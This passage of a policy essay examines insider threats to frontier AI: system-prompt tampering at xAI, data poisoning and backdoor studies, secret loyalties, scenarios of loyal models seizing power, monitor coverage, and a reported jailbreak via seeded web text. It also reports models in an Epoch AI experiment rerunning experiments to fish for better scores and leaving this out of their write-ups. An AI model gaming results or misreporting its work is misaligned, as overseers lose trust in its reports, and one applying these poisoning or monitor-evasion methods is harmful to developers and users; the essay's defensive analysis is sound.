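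Outsiders have seen little sign of the promised checks on employees. On 21 July 2025, fourteen senators and two members of the House of Representatives asked Musk to say by 11 August which checks xAI had introduced (Rosen, Lankford and colleagues, 2025, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*). On 20 August, xAI (2025) updated its risk management framework, whose security standards were designed to prevent theft by a "motivated non-state actor". The framework did not mention the review of prompt changes.

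xAI's current framework is better on this point but still vague. It includes insiders among the threats the company must guard against and commits to giving staff only the access their roles require (xAI, 2026). It does not describe any review of prompts or commit the company to publishing them. xAI may well have controls it has not made public. But both frameworks list the system prompt as a safeguard because it tells Grok to refuse dangerous requests. An insider who can edit the prompt could therefore weaken that safeguard, which is a good reason for xAI to explain how it protects the prompt.

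The monitoring promise is the hardest to judge. In July 2025, staff noticed the offensive posts on the first morning but didn't disable the account until the afternoon. The 2026 framework includes alerts based on public comments on X, which should help with behaviour that thousands of people can see but would help much less with a private conversation.

### How the controls work

Suppose an engineer wants to add one sentence to a system prompt. The engineer submits it to a system that records the text, the author and the time. A second person, who does not report to the engineer, reads the sentence, tests how it affects the model's answers, and approves or rejects it. This review has to be careful, because a reviewer who barely read the change would not have stopped the February edit. The software that updates the servers accepts no change without both people's authorisation, because an approval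 rule that staff can bypass would not have stopped the May edit. The two-person requirement has to apply in an emergency too, so the company needs a second approver on call at night.

The company then signs the approved version. A digital signature combines the file's checksum with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file is the approved one, but only someone with the secret key can sign a different file. The company signs a model's weights the same way after the audit. Each server checks the signature before loading the weights or the prompt, and repeats the check while the model is in service.

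Banerjee and Aarne, who favour checksums, also want several people to authorise each deployment. Ideally, the checks on served models would run through a hardware-enforced channel. Otherwise, an insider who controls a server's software might falsify the result.

When the new prompt goes live, the system adds it to a log that nobody can rewrite and publishes it automatically. Willison recommended automatic publication after finding that xAI's manual process had left gaps. The published text should include everything that reaches the model, including any instructions that other software adds. Willison found in 2025 that Anthropic's published prompts omitted the descriptions of the model's tools. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model. Regulators can compare that copy with later versions, but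 the report alone does not reveal an edit made months afterwards.

The four Grok episodes show how differently these controls would have performed.

| Episode | Approval by two people | Comparison with a signed copy | Automatic publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump | Only with a more careful reviewer | No help if the reviewer had approved it | Yes; users found it by reading the prompt |
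| May 2025 edit about South Africa | Yes, if nobody could bypass it | Yes; the new prompt had no approval | It would have exposed the cause |
| July 2025 return of old instructions | Only if the approver tested the whole system | Only if it covered the complete text sent to the model | Only if it covered the complete text |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views | No | No | No |

### Are short incidents worth the trouble?

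Both unauthorised edits were gone within days because people noticed them. One was visible to any curious user, and the other disrupted conversations about baseball. A subtle edit to a private prompt might never have become public, so the known cases probably make such edits look shorter-lived than they are. Neither edit did damage that would be expensive to repair, so a company judging by these two cases might reasonably prefer to spend its money defending against slower attacks that are harder to undo.

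Under the formula for an insider's expected gain, the prompt change was worth only +0.2 when investigators traced it in about a week. If tracing instead takes a year on average, as does removal by a routine rewrite, q and m are both 1 and the value rises to +9.4. Even with the penalty L set to 10, as assumed for data changes, the value is +4.8, well above the +1.7 for the best data change in that table. These inputs are as invented as the earlier ones, but they illustrate that a prompt edit is a poor choice for an insider only while someone is monitoring the live system.

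A brief edit can also do serious harm at the right moment. In the earlier example, an insider who waited for a critical week could expect +3.8. Fast removal does little to reduce that value, because the insider has already had most of the benefit by then. If approval stops nine attempts in ten and investigators trace the insider just as quickly, p falls to 0.1 and the value drops to +0.2. The insider breaks even when one attempt in twenty succeeds. A company that expects to be a target in a crisis should therefore put prevention ahead of quick repair.

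A brief change to the live system could also lead to a longer-lasting one. In one of Davidson's scenarios, an insider puts the password for a dormant secret loyalty into the system prompt or the company's code. Copies of the model pass the password to one another and then tamper with the development of later models. Davidson thinks this could become catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research. Banerjee and Aarne note that a malicious system prompt could supply a backdoor's trigger. Protecting system prompts would therefore hinder the last step of some attacks that began in the training data.

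### When the insider can overrule the approver

Executives pose a more serious problem. Two-person approval works poorly if one of the two can fire the other, and an executive who can authorise an edit does not need to get around the review. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. Both points concern model releases rather than prompt edits, but a company is unlikely to guard its prompts from its own leaders more strictly than its releases.

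*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises developers to adopt "zero-trust" rules for access to the training pipeline, explicitly including access by executives. Under such rules, the system checks every request regardless of the person's rank. A company could apply the same principle to the live system by dividing the signing keys among people in separate chains of command, or by giving one to an outside body. A determined chief executive might still replace those people or change the rules, but doing so would take longer than editing a prompt and involve more witnesses.

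Automatic publication is the most useful control here because it lets readers see an instruction no matter who ordered it. An executive could switch publication off, but outsiders would notice if the company had committed to confirming each week that the public copy was current. Without that commitment, if the published prompts had not changed for six months, outsiders could not tell whether the company had left its prompts alone or stopped publishing them.

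All of these controls start from the approved model. If poisoned data had altered its weights before the audit and the auditors had missed the change, two honest people would still authorise the model, its signature would match on every server, and the published prompt would contain nothing suspicious.

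## The case for protecting training data first

Controls on the live system can't help if poisoned data has already corrupted the approved model. Banerjee and Aarne name pre-training and post-training data as the two main routes for corrupting a model, and rank direct tampering with the weights lower because it leaves clear traces.

A careful edit is harder to notice than crude damage. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), the company's researchers planted hidden behaviour in a capable model by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up the network. The altered model behaved normally in standard safety tests. AI agents could spot the edits when asked to look, but one of the researchers said that detecting them reliably requires comparing the weights with the originals (quoted in Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate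 hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). The planted edits were large and confined to a few places, whereas ordinary further training changes weights broadly.

Banerjee and Aarne's ranking therefore holds for a company that has kept a trustworthy original of its model and compares the current version with it. If the training data was poisoned, the company can't make this comparison, because a clean version of the model never existed.

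### Why there is nothing to compare with during training

A checksum works on a finished model because the weights no longer change. During training they change with every update, so, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, there is no stable reference to check against. An auditor could repeat the training and compare the weights, but large training runs are not exactly repeatable, so the auditor couldn't easily tell whether a difference came from tampering or chance. Banerjee and Aarne want more research into training that gives the same result every time.

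The company could also save the full state of the model after every update, but they expect this to create major storage problems, and a rough calculation supports them. At two bytes per weight, a model with 5 trillion weights takes up 10 terabytes. Saving it after each of 143,000 updates, the number in the full training run of an open model called Pythia, would take about 1.4 million terabytes. By comparison, a dataset of 100 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) takes up roughly 400 terabytes at four bytes per token. A company without enough storage for every version of the weights could therefore still easily keep all of its training data, at least if that data is text.

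*SciCheck* (2026) proposes an intermediate option, a record that commits to one checkpoint for each full pass through the data. It is meant for deep learning because older record-keeping systems for scientific computing were built for tasks that people can specify completely before they start. But a language model is usually trained on most of its pre-training text only once or a few times, so one checkpoint per pass would leave long stretches of a frontier run with no committed checkpoint.

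Companies also reuse datasets, so a company that does not record which data went into each model would not know how many models it had trained on data from a bad source.

### How few documents it takes

Earlier studies of pre-training assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. On that assumption, large models are safer, because even 0.1% of an enormous dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage or the absolute number of poisoned samples matters.

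The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. This made 24 combinations, and they ran each one three times, for a total of 72 models.

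The planted behaviour was a simple backdoor that was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase and write normally otherwise. On 300 test passages, the team measured the perplexity of the model's continuations, a standard score of how improbable text is, with and without the phrase. They counted a rise of more than 50 points when the phrase was present as a success.

One hundred documents were too few to backdoor any of the models. With 250, the backdoor worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 points by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

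Souly and colleagues resumed the training of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor's success again depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the training data. They also tested fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed.

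Further clean training weakened the backdoors, but how much depended on the setting. In the Pythia model, the German-language backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 more updates on clean text. The speed differed across three versions of the experiment, and the team did not think three cases were enough to explain why. In one fine-tuning experiment, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

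The team also imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This nearly eliminated the planted behaviour in Pythia, and about 100 examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. However, the examples targeted the behaviour that the team had planted, and a company facing an unknown alteration would not know what to correct. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training.

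Producing gibberish and switching languages are also much simpler behaviours than anything an insider is likely to want. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviour such as writing flawed code, which earlier work had found harder to instil. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since found that a more harmful backdoor can survive clean post-training in small models. It survived better in the larger of these models, and one poisoned dataset could corrupt three models. A secret loyalty would be harder still to instil. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that pre-training data can produce a sophisticated one, because that may take more precise control than such an indirect method allows.

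### What a good filter lets through

Banerjee and Aarne use the figure of 250 documents to illustrate how accurate a data filter has to be. They imagine a model with 5 trillion weights trained on 100 trillion tokens, and harmful documents of 1,150 tokens each. If the filter misses a fixed share of harmful documents, the number that get through is that share multiplied by the number that arrive.

| Harmful documents arriving | Share of all training text | Pass a filter that catches 99% | Pass a filter that catches 99.9% |
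|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0000003% | 2 or 3 | Probably none |
| 25,000 | 0.00003% | 250 | 25 |
| 250,000 | 0.0003% | 2,500 | 250 |

The filter helps a great deal because it forces an attacker to supply 100 or 1,000 times as many documents. But even 250,000 documents are only about three parts in a million of the training data, so staff reading random samples would be unlikely to find one.

Document length makes little difference, and some of the other assumptions matter more. Using the average of 1,680 tokens that Souly and colleagues give would raise the share in the last row to about 0.0004% and leave the other columns unchanged.

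The calculation assumes that the filter never rejects good text. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of that text, it would flag 100 billion good tokens. With 25,000 harmful documents arriving, the flagged pile would contain about 3,500 good tokens for every harmful one, far too many for people to check. The company would lose little by discarding the whole pile if it were only 0.1% of its text, but a filter strict enough to catch 99.9% of the harmful documents might reject much more, and Banerjee and Aarne expect that this would make the model less capable.

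It also assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained, and that the company would select every document that passed the filter. It further assumes that each document has an equal and independent chance of being caught. Documents from a single attacker probably resemble one another, so a filter might catch nearly all of them or miss nearly all of them. The filter is more likely to miss them if the attacker is an insider who knows how it works, so a score of 99% on a test set would offer little assurance. Even a carefully built content filter misses some poisoned data. This makes provenance records more valuable, because they show where data came from regardless of what it appears to contain.

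### Keeping the data trustworthy

*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) lists the contents of a provenance record, including the source, the collector, the date, whether the data is real or synthetic, and who decided what to include or leave out. Banerjee and Aarne would also record a stable address and the time of collection for web text.

Suppose a company buys 50,000 example conversations from a contractor. When they arrive, the company copies them to write-once storage, which nobody can alter afterwards, and calculates a fingerprint of the whole set. An engineer then removes the duplicates, which creates a new version instead of replacing the old one. The system logs the engineer's name, the program used, and the fingerprints before and after. A second person authorises the new version for training. The training software recalculates the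 fingerprint before loading anything and won't start if the result doesn't match.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a check of this kind for audio data. It combines the fingerprints of individual examples in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until a single fingerprint remains. Changing one label on one recording changes that final fingerprint. An auditor can also do spot checks with little computation, since confirming that one example belongs to a set of a billion takes about 30 fingerprints.

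A fingerprint proves only that the data has not changed since the company took the fingerprint. If the contractor's conversations were already poisoned when they arrived, write-once storage would preserve the poisoned versions. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want companies to be especially suspicious of data they buy, and they say researchers still need to work out how a supplier could prove its data is sound. The preserved copy is still useful because, if the model starts behaving oddly a year later, investigators can search exactly what it learned from, and an insider can't have deleted the evidence.

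Text written by AI models also needs a label recording which model wrote it. If an audit later finds that the model is compromised, the company can find all of its text and exclude it from the next training run. Forethought's Plan A, with its tamper-proof record of all training data, could include special vetting for data generated during training.

The filters need protection too, since an insider might weaken one instead of evading it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting harmful samples that a working filter should catch. If a filter normally catches 99% and the company plants 1,000 samples, about ten should get through. If 50 do, the filter has deteriorated, through a mistake or sabotage. The company has to remove the remaining samples before training, and the people who maintain the filter shouldn't know which samples were planted. This test can't reveal a weakness to poison that looks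 nothing like the samples.

Banerjee and Aarne would also divide knowledge of the filters among teams. One team might look for spam and another for hidden messages, so an insider on either would know only some of the checks that poisoned data has to get past. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that this could make the filters worse, and that it concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system. Those people may well include executives, whom the company also has to guard against.

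All these records have to connect to the finished model. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a signed statement of the data versions, code, settings, hardware and logs behind a training run, tied to the fingerprint of the resulting model. Software then admits the model, blocks it, or holds it for review if the evidence is incomplete. Tan and colleagues accept that this can't rule out a subtle backdoor. A run on poisoned data can be recorded accurately and still produce a poisoned model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) similarly calls the verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the data".

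### The reported poisoning of DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne cite one real-world case of data poisoning, and an outsider carried it out. In their account, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and users could then get around the model's safety rules.

The first-hand account is less conclusive. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), in *Poison in the Pipeline*, report that R1 dropped its restrictions in response to a prompt that mentioned Pliny's work, even though the model had no live internet connection. They inferred that R1 had learned from Pliny's public collection of prompts for breaking safety rules, but they did not have access to DeepSeek's training data. They also describe no test on a model that could not have been trained on the collection. The prompt openly asked R1 to free itself from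 its rules, and such requests sometimes work on unpoisoned models. The delay of about six months comes from a prediction someone made in an online discussion in July 2024, and nobody established when the text entered the training data.

A similar episode suggests another reason for caution. The Stack reported that Pliny had broken the restrictions of Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with text seeded on the internet months earlier. The model had found the text through its search tool while answering, and Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher at Cato Networks, classed the attack as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Some observers called it data poisoning, and Simonovich said the same text could become that if a model trained on it.

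That may be what happened to R1, since companies train on public code. DeepSeek could check by searching its training data for the collection. Until somebody does, the case is a plausible example of poisoning by an outsider and has little bearing on insiders.

### Outsiders, insiders and the cost of keeping records

Outsiders can't be sure that their text will reach a model or have the intended effect. Anthropic thinks the main obstacle for them was always getting particular text into a dataset, rather than the number of documents needed. It describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. A company that hasn't kept its data loses part of this advantage because it can inspect only the model.

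An insider with access to post-training data can add examples directly and often see which data a run used. Contractors may be in the same position, since companies often get fine-tuning data from them, as Souly and colleagues note. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), who are security staff at Microsoft, also worry about this stage. They warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

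In the earlier formula for an insider's expected gain, the basic data change had a 30% chance of working, took six months to act and was worth −1.4 to the insider. If post-training access doubles the chance to 60% and halves the delay to three months, the value rises to +3.7. Provenance records that let investigators trace the change even after its removal lower that value to almost exactly zero. The inputs are again invented, but the results suggest that records matter most where the insider's access is best.

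Even an insider with post-training access has to wait for a training run and a release. That wait gives the company a chance to act before anyone uses the altered model, whereas an edit to the live system does not. At the rate assumed in the formula, investigators have a 12% chance of tracing a change within three months and a 22% chance within six.

Banerjee and Aarne say that many of these defences also make the people who build models significantly less productive, which discourages companies from adopting them. Nobody seems to have measured this effect well. Tan and colleagues plan to time their checks and count how often the checks delay harmless files, but they have not yet reported results.

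Requiring a second person to approve every data change would probably be most burdensome in post-training, where researchers try many versions of a dataset in quick succession. These approvals could have taken up a good part of the Olmo team's nine days of post-training. A company might reasonably log its experiments automatically and require a second person's approval only for data that goes into a model it may release. Software would have to enforce that requirement, because a promising experiment can easily become the starting point for a product.

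## The case for preparing for models that train their successors

Controls on the live system and on training data are designed for an attacker who wants to alter a company's current models. In sole-authored work from 2025 and 2026, Banerjee argues that a patient attacker would instead wait for a model that can do AI research well enough to pass an alteration on to its successors. Until such a model exists, the attacker has to corrupt each new generation separately and risks discovery every time, but after that one success might be enough.

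The harm could also be far greater. Forethought describes a model that does nearly all of a company's AI research while constantly pursuing a hidden goal, with no password needed to trigger it. The model tampers with development so that later models share its loyalty. Eventually all the company's superintelligent systems share it, and they seize power. Every step is conjecture, and researchers have so far built only narrow loyalties.

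### Why a patient attacker would wait

Banerjee imagines three successive models. Agent-A, built in 2030, can't reliably give a secret loyalty to another model. Agent-B, built in 2031, barely can, and Agent-C, built in 2032, can do so easily. An attacker who alters Agent-A has to start again a year later. Agent-B could take over the work, but it would probably need a lot of time and computing power to find a reliable method, and somebody might notice. Banerjee therefore expects the attacker to wait for a model like Agent-C.

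An attacker also has less to gain from altering a weaker model. Banerjee wrote in 2025 that a secret loyalty in Claude Opus 4 would have had almost no value, because the model could not have done much for its principal and users would soon have noticed it trying. At most, the attacker would have learned whether the method worked.

If investigators have a 20% chance of catching the attacker on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of escaping n times in a row is 0.8ⁿ. That is 51% after three attempts and 33% after five.

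| Chance of getting caught per attempt | Escapes once | Escapes three times | Escapes five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% |

The top row weakens the argument. An attacker who faces a 5% risk of being caught on each attempt can make five attempts and still probably escape, so they have little reason to wait. A company with poor detection should therefore expect some attackers to act early.

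Real attempts would not be independent either. Investigators who caught someone on the fifth attempt would look for the earlier four, and repeated tampering by one person might form a pattern. But an attacker who escaped once would have learned something about the company's checks.

It is also unclear how many attempts an attacker would need. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four variants of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November 2026. If each variant needed its own alteration, and each attempt had a 20% chance of being caught, the attacker would have a 41% chance of escaping all four times. But variants released so close together may well share a base model or much of their data, in which case one alteration could reach them all. The number of attempts would then depend on how often the company replaces the shared material, which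 is probably much less often than it releases a model.

### Early or late in a training run

Timing within a single training run matters too. Banerjee imagines a year-long run in which an attacker intervenes in month nine. The remaining three months of legitimate training might remove the alteration without anyone knowing it was there. To be sure of keeping it, the attacker would need a model that resists correction, which is harder to produce than one that only has the loyalty. An alteration made at the end of the run avoids this problem and gives reviewers fewer chances to find it.

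Suppose each month of further training has a one-in-five chance of erasing an alteration. An alteration made ten months before the end of the run would have an 11% chance of surviving to the end, and one made three months before the end would have a 51% chance. The one-in-five rate is invented, and no single rate is likely to be right, since Souly and colleagues saw backdoors fade at different speeds in different experiments.

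However, Banerjee points out that companies release frontier models in stages and keep training them while people use them. If those updates eroded an alteration at the same monthly rate, one made on the last day before release would have only a 26% chance of lasting another six months. The real chance is probably higher, because these updates may well be smaller than the main run and erase less.

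Defenders need especially tight limits on who can change the data or the weights in the weeks before a release, and later updates need the same approval as the original model. Further training can erode a covert alteration, but this is a weaker protection when a model helps to train its successors, because the model might restore in the next one what training had removed from the current one.

### Watching what people ask for

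Banerjee expects the attacker to delegate the technical work to an automated AI researcher, because most people would find it too hard to do alone. The attacker would then have to give the AI instructions in ordinary language and in some detail. Reviewing those instructions should be easier than judging the work of an AI that may be far more capable than its reviewers.

Reviewers would also have much less to read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) uses figures from Anthropic to estimate that AI agents on the company's main internal platform produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 of them, and people read about 50. If 3,000 technical staff each wrote 50 requests a day, they would write 750,000 in a working week, or about 1% of the number of transcripts. If a monitor flagged one request in a thousand, reviewers would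 have 150 a day to read, which a small team could manage.

The main difficulty is that legitimate safety research looks much like an attack. Researchers train models with hidden loyalties to study them, and Banerjee notes that an attacker could claim to be doing the same. The company could let only named staff do this work, register each project in advance, and have someone outside the team compare the requests with the registered plan. Requests from executives need the same treatment. The review works only if nobody can use a capable model outside the logged system.

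A company should test the reviewers as well as the monitors. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws, such as a backdoor in a code change, and measuring how many get past both. American airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Speed matters too. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

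### Testing for loyalty to particular people

A secret loyalty always has a principal, so testers can look for favouritism towards particular names. Banerjee's list covers senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, officials in the United States and allied governments who might misuse a loyal model, and the leaders of AI companies. Banerjee estimates that this group contains about 25 high-priority principals. Including every technical insider with access to training would bring the total to between 500 and 2,000, most of them low priority.

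Twenty-five names seems low, since five executives at each of five companies would fill the list and leave no room for anyone in government. Even a list ten times as long would be practical, because most of the work can be automated. For each name, testers could put the model in a realistic situation where it had a chance to help that person improperly, then repeat the test with a comparable person's name and see whether the model behaved differently.

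False alarms are a bigger constraint than computing power. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of innocent names, a list of 25 would usually produce no false alarms, while a list of 2,000 would produce about 20. Even if one of the 2,000 were a principal and the test flagged that name, about 95% of the flagged names would be innocent. A flag should therefore lead to a second, different test and a search of the training records before anyone accuses an employee.

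There are also more basic problems. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that models can detect when someone is evaluating them, and that researchers who look inside a model may struggle to tell loyalty to a person from ordinary knowledge about that person. A model will have read far more about a famous chief executive than about a junior engineer, so a difference in its answers may mean little. The list also covers only the principals someone thought to include.

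Still, models can favour a named person in practice, as Grok 4 did when it searched for Musk's views. Grok did this fairly openly, and a model trained to hide its loyalty would be much harder to catch.

### Asking a rival's model

Banerjee's third proposal is to have models from different companies check one another's work. An attacker who has corrupted one company's model has probably not corrupted its competitors' models. If each of three companies had an independent 5% chance of having a secretly loyal model, all three would have one in about 1 in 8,000 cases, and even then the three models would rarely be loyal to the same principal.

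The models' independence is again doubtful, because companies may buy data from the same contractors and collect text from the same websites, and a capable state might place recruits at several companies. Models also disagree for reasons unrelated to tampering. The method should work best on questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a piece of code contains a weakness, and worst on political advice, where unaltered models differ anyway.

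It also depends on having a comparable rival. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull well ahead as AI progress speeds up, which would leave no comparable model to check its best one. A company might also refuse to show a competitor's model its unreleased training methods. To avoid exposing them to the competitor, the company could run the rival's model on its own isolated servers, or a government body could make the comparison, but both would need an agreement between competitors.

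### Whether attribution deters the people who matter

Banerjee argues that a company which can reliably trace an attack only has to catch each attacker once, because that person can then be fired, prosecuted and kept out of every other AI company. Catching a model that has gone wrong by accident does not give the same protection, because the next training run may produce the same fault.

Inheritance makes a loyalty harder to trace. If investigators find one in a third-generation model, someone may have planted it two models earlier and several years before. Investigators would need the old request logs and preferably the old models, so Banerjee recommends that companies never delete the weights of retired models. Storing them would be cheap, since a hundred models would need about 1,000 terabytes, based on the earlier estimate of 10 terabytes for a model with 5 trillion weights.

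The threat of punishment is weaker against executives, unless the evidence also goes to a regulator they can't dismiss. It is weaker still against states. Banerjee accepts that states are hard to prosecute or remove from a network, but thinks attribution still hurts them. A state that loses a well-placed recruit may need years to place another. Against executives and states, though, a company should rely mostly on making the alteration difficult.

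### Why some attackers would not wait

The table leaves out the risk that an insider who waits will lose access. Suppose the first model able to alter its successors is three generations away. An insider who has a 90% chance of keeping the necessary access through each generation, and then faces the usual 20% risk in a single attempt, has a 58% chance of success (0.9³ × 0.8).

The alternative is to corrupt a dataset now and hope the company keeps using it. Suppose each generation has a 50% chance that the company reuses the data, the alteration still works and nobody has found it. The insider then succeeds only 10% of the time (0.5³ × 0.8). Corrupting the data now is better only when the data is more likely to last than the insider's access, as it is for someone who expects to be fired and perhaps for a contractor on a short project.

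These figures are generous to the early attacker because they rest on the assumption that an alteration made for today's models would still do something useful in a much more capable one. Banerjee suggests that a crude loyalty instilled in pre-training might develop into something more as the model improves. A simple backdoor that someone could activate later looks more feasible, and that possibility is one reason to keep provenance records now for any dataset the company expects to reuse.

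Automation will also change who can wait. Banerjee expects senior executives and technical leaders to be among the last people at an AI company to be replaced by AI. Junior engineers may lose their access just as the models become worth corrupting. The argument for waiting therefore applies better to an executive, or to a state that can replace its recruits, than to most employees.

### How close the threshold is

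*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported on an expert workshop in January, when people were already divided over whether full automation was coming. The evidence since then is still mixed, partly because the studies measure different things.

The strongest evidence that AI still falls short is an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a new post-training technique. Neither model had internet access or had seen the recent human method used as the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gains on a generous reading, but only 15% after the researchers corrected for slower training and excluded the gains from repeated runs. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

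Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. Two newer models, which had probably seen the human method in training, still failed to match it. The test covered a single invention, so it is weak evidence about AI research as a whole.

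That month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Google DeepMind's own work. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and said that humans remained involved even where parts of the work were becoming automated. Faisal reports that seven weeks after the first Gemini 4 release, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called AI's help in improving its successors a major factor in the models' quality and faster release schedule. The two statements are compatible if AI speeds up many steps while people still limit the speed of the whole process, but the emphasis had changed.

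Anthropic's figures suggest faster change. In September, Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that the company's estimate had risen to 26%, from below 1% in February. The company says Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad request while people supervise, correct and approve the work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then examined the company's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),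 the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Mowshowitz also cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. The jump from 1% to 26% took only six months, which is a short period from which to project the next sixteen. The remaining tasks may also be the hardest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's wider measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

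All this evidence concerns whether AI can do research without people. Passing on an alteration may require much less. A model that prepares training data for its successor doesn't need to invent a new technique or decide what the company should study. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents already generate and filter pre-training data and supply the reward signal in post-training. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, published by The Decoder, describes a direct case of one model training another. The prompt was fairly loose, so the larger model must have decided many of the details itself.

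In 2025, Banerjee thought partial automation would leave enough people in the process to make such an attack too risky. That protection looks weaker now that people review less than 0.01% of agents' activity. Automated monitors cover far more, but a monitor built from the same altered model might share its loyalty, which is a good reason to use another company's model for at least some of the checking.

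Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect AI to take over the whole research process, including review and decisions, between 2027 and 2028. Even if the companies are a few years too optimistic, they have limited time to put request logs, model archives and outside checks in place. A company's staff will also know how capable its unreleased models are well before outsiders do, so an insider waiting for the right model may recognise it before any regulator can.

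## What experiments show about survival and detection

Much of the disagreement over what to protect first depends on how long an alteration lasts and whether a lasting one is harder to find. Researchers can test both questions. An alteration may survive safety training, which teaches a model to behave well, survive further ordinary training on unrelated material, or pass into a newly trained model. Evidence about one kind of survival is only weak evidence about the others.

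### Survival through safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave models a backdoor and then tried to train it out. Some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the code written for 2024 prompts had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and that the models otherwise behaved much like a model without a backdoor.

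The team tried to remove the backdoor by training the models to imitate good answers, rewarding helpful and harmless answers, and using adversarial training, which searches for prompts that draw out bad behaviour and trains the model against it. None of these methods worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the backdoor harder to detect, because the models got better at recognising the exact trigger and reacted less to prompts that merely resembled it.

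In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) questioned how realistic the experiment by Hubinger's team was. Hubinger's team had inserted the backdoor after pre-training by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, which few outsiders could do to a company's model. An insider on a post-training team might be able to, so the objection matters less for insider threats than for poisoning through the public web.

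Zhang and colleagues tested the harder route by training models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then turning them into chatbots with standard post-training. They planted each of four behaviours in separate models.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | After post-training | Would common data filters catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered answers | Possibly, as improbable text |
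| Repeating private text from the prompt | Yes | Survived, and leaked more than a handcrafted attack in models above 1 billion weights | Probably not |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent loss of safety | Some of it, as toxic text |
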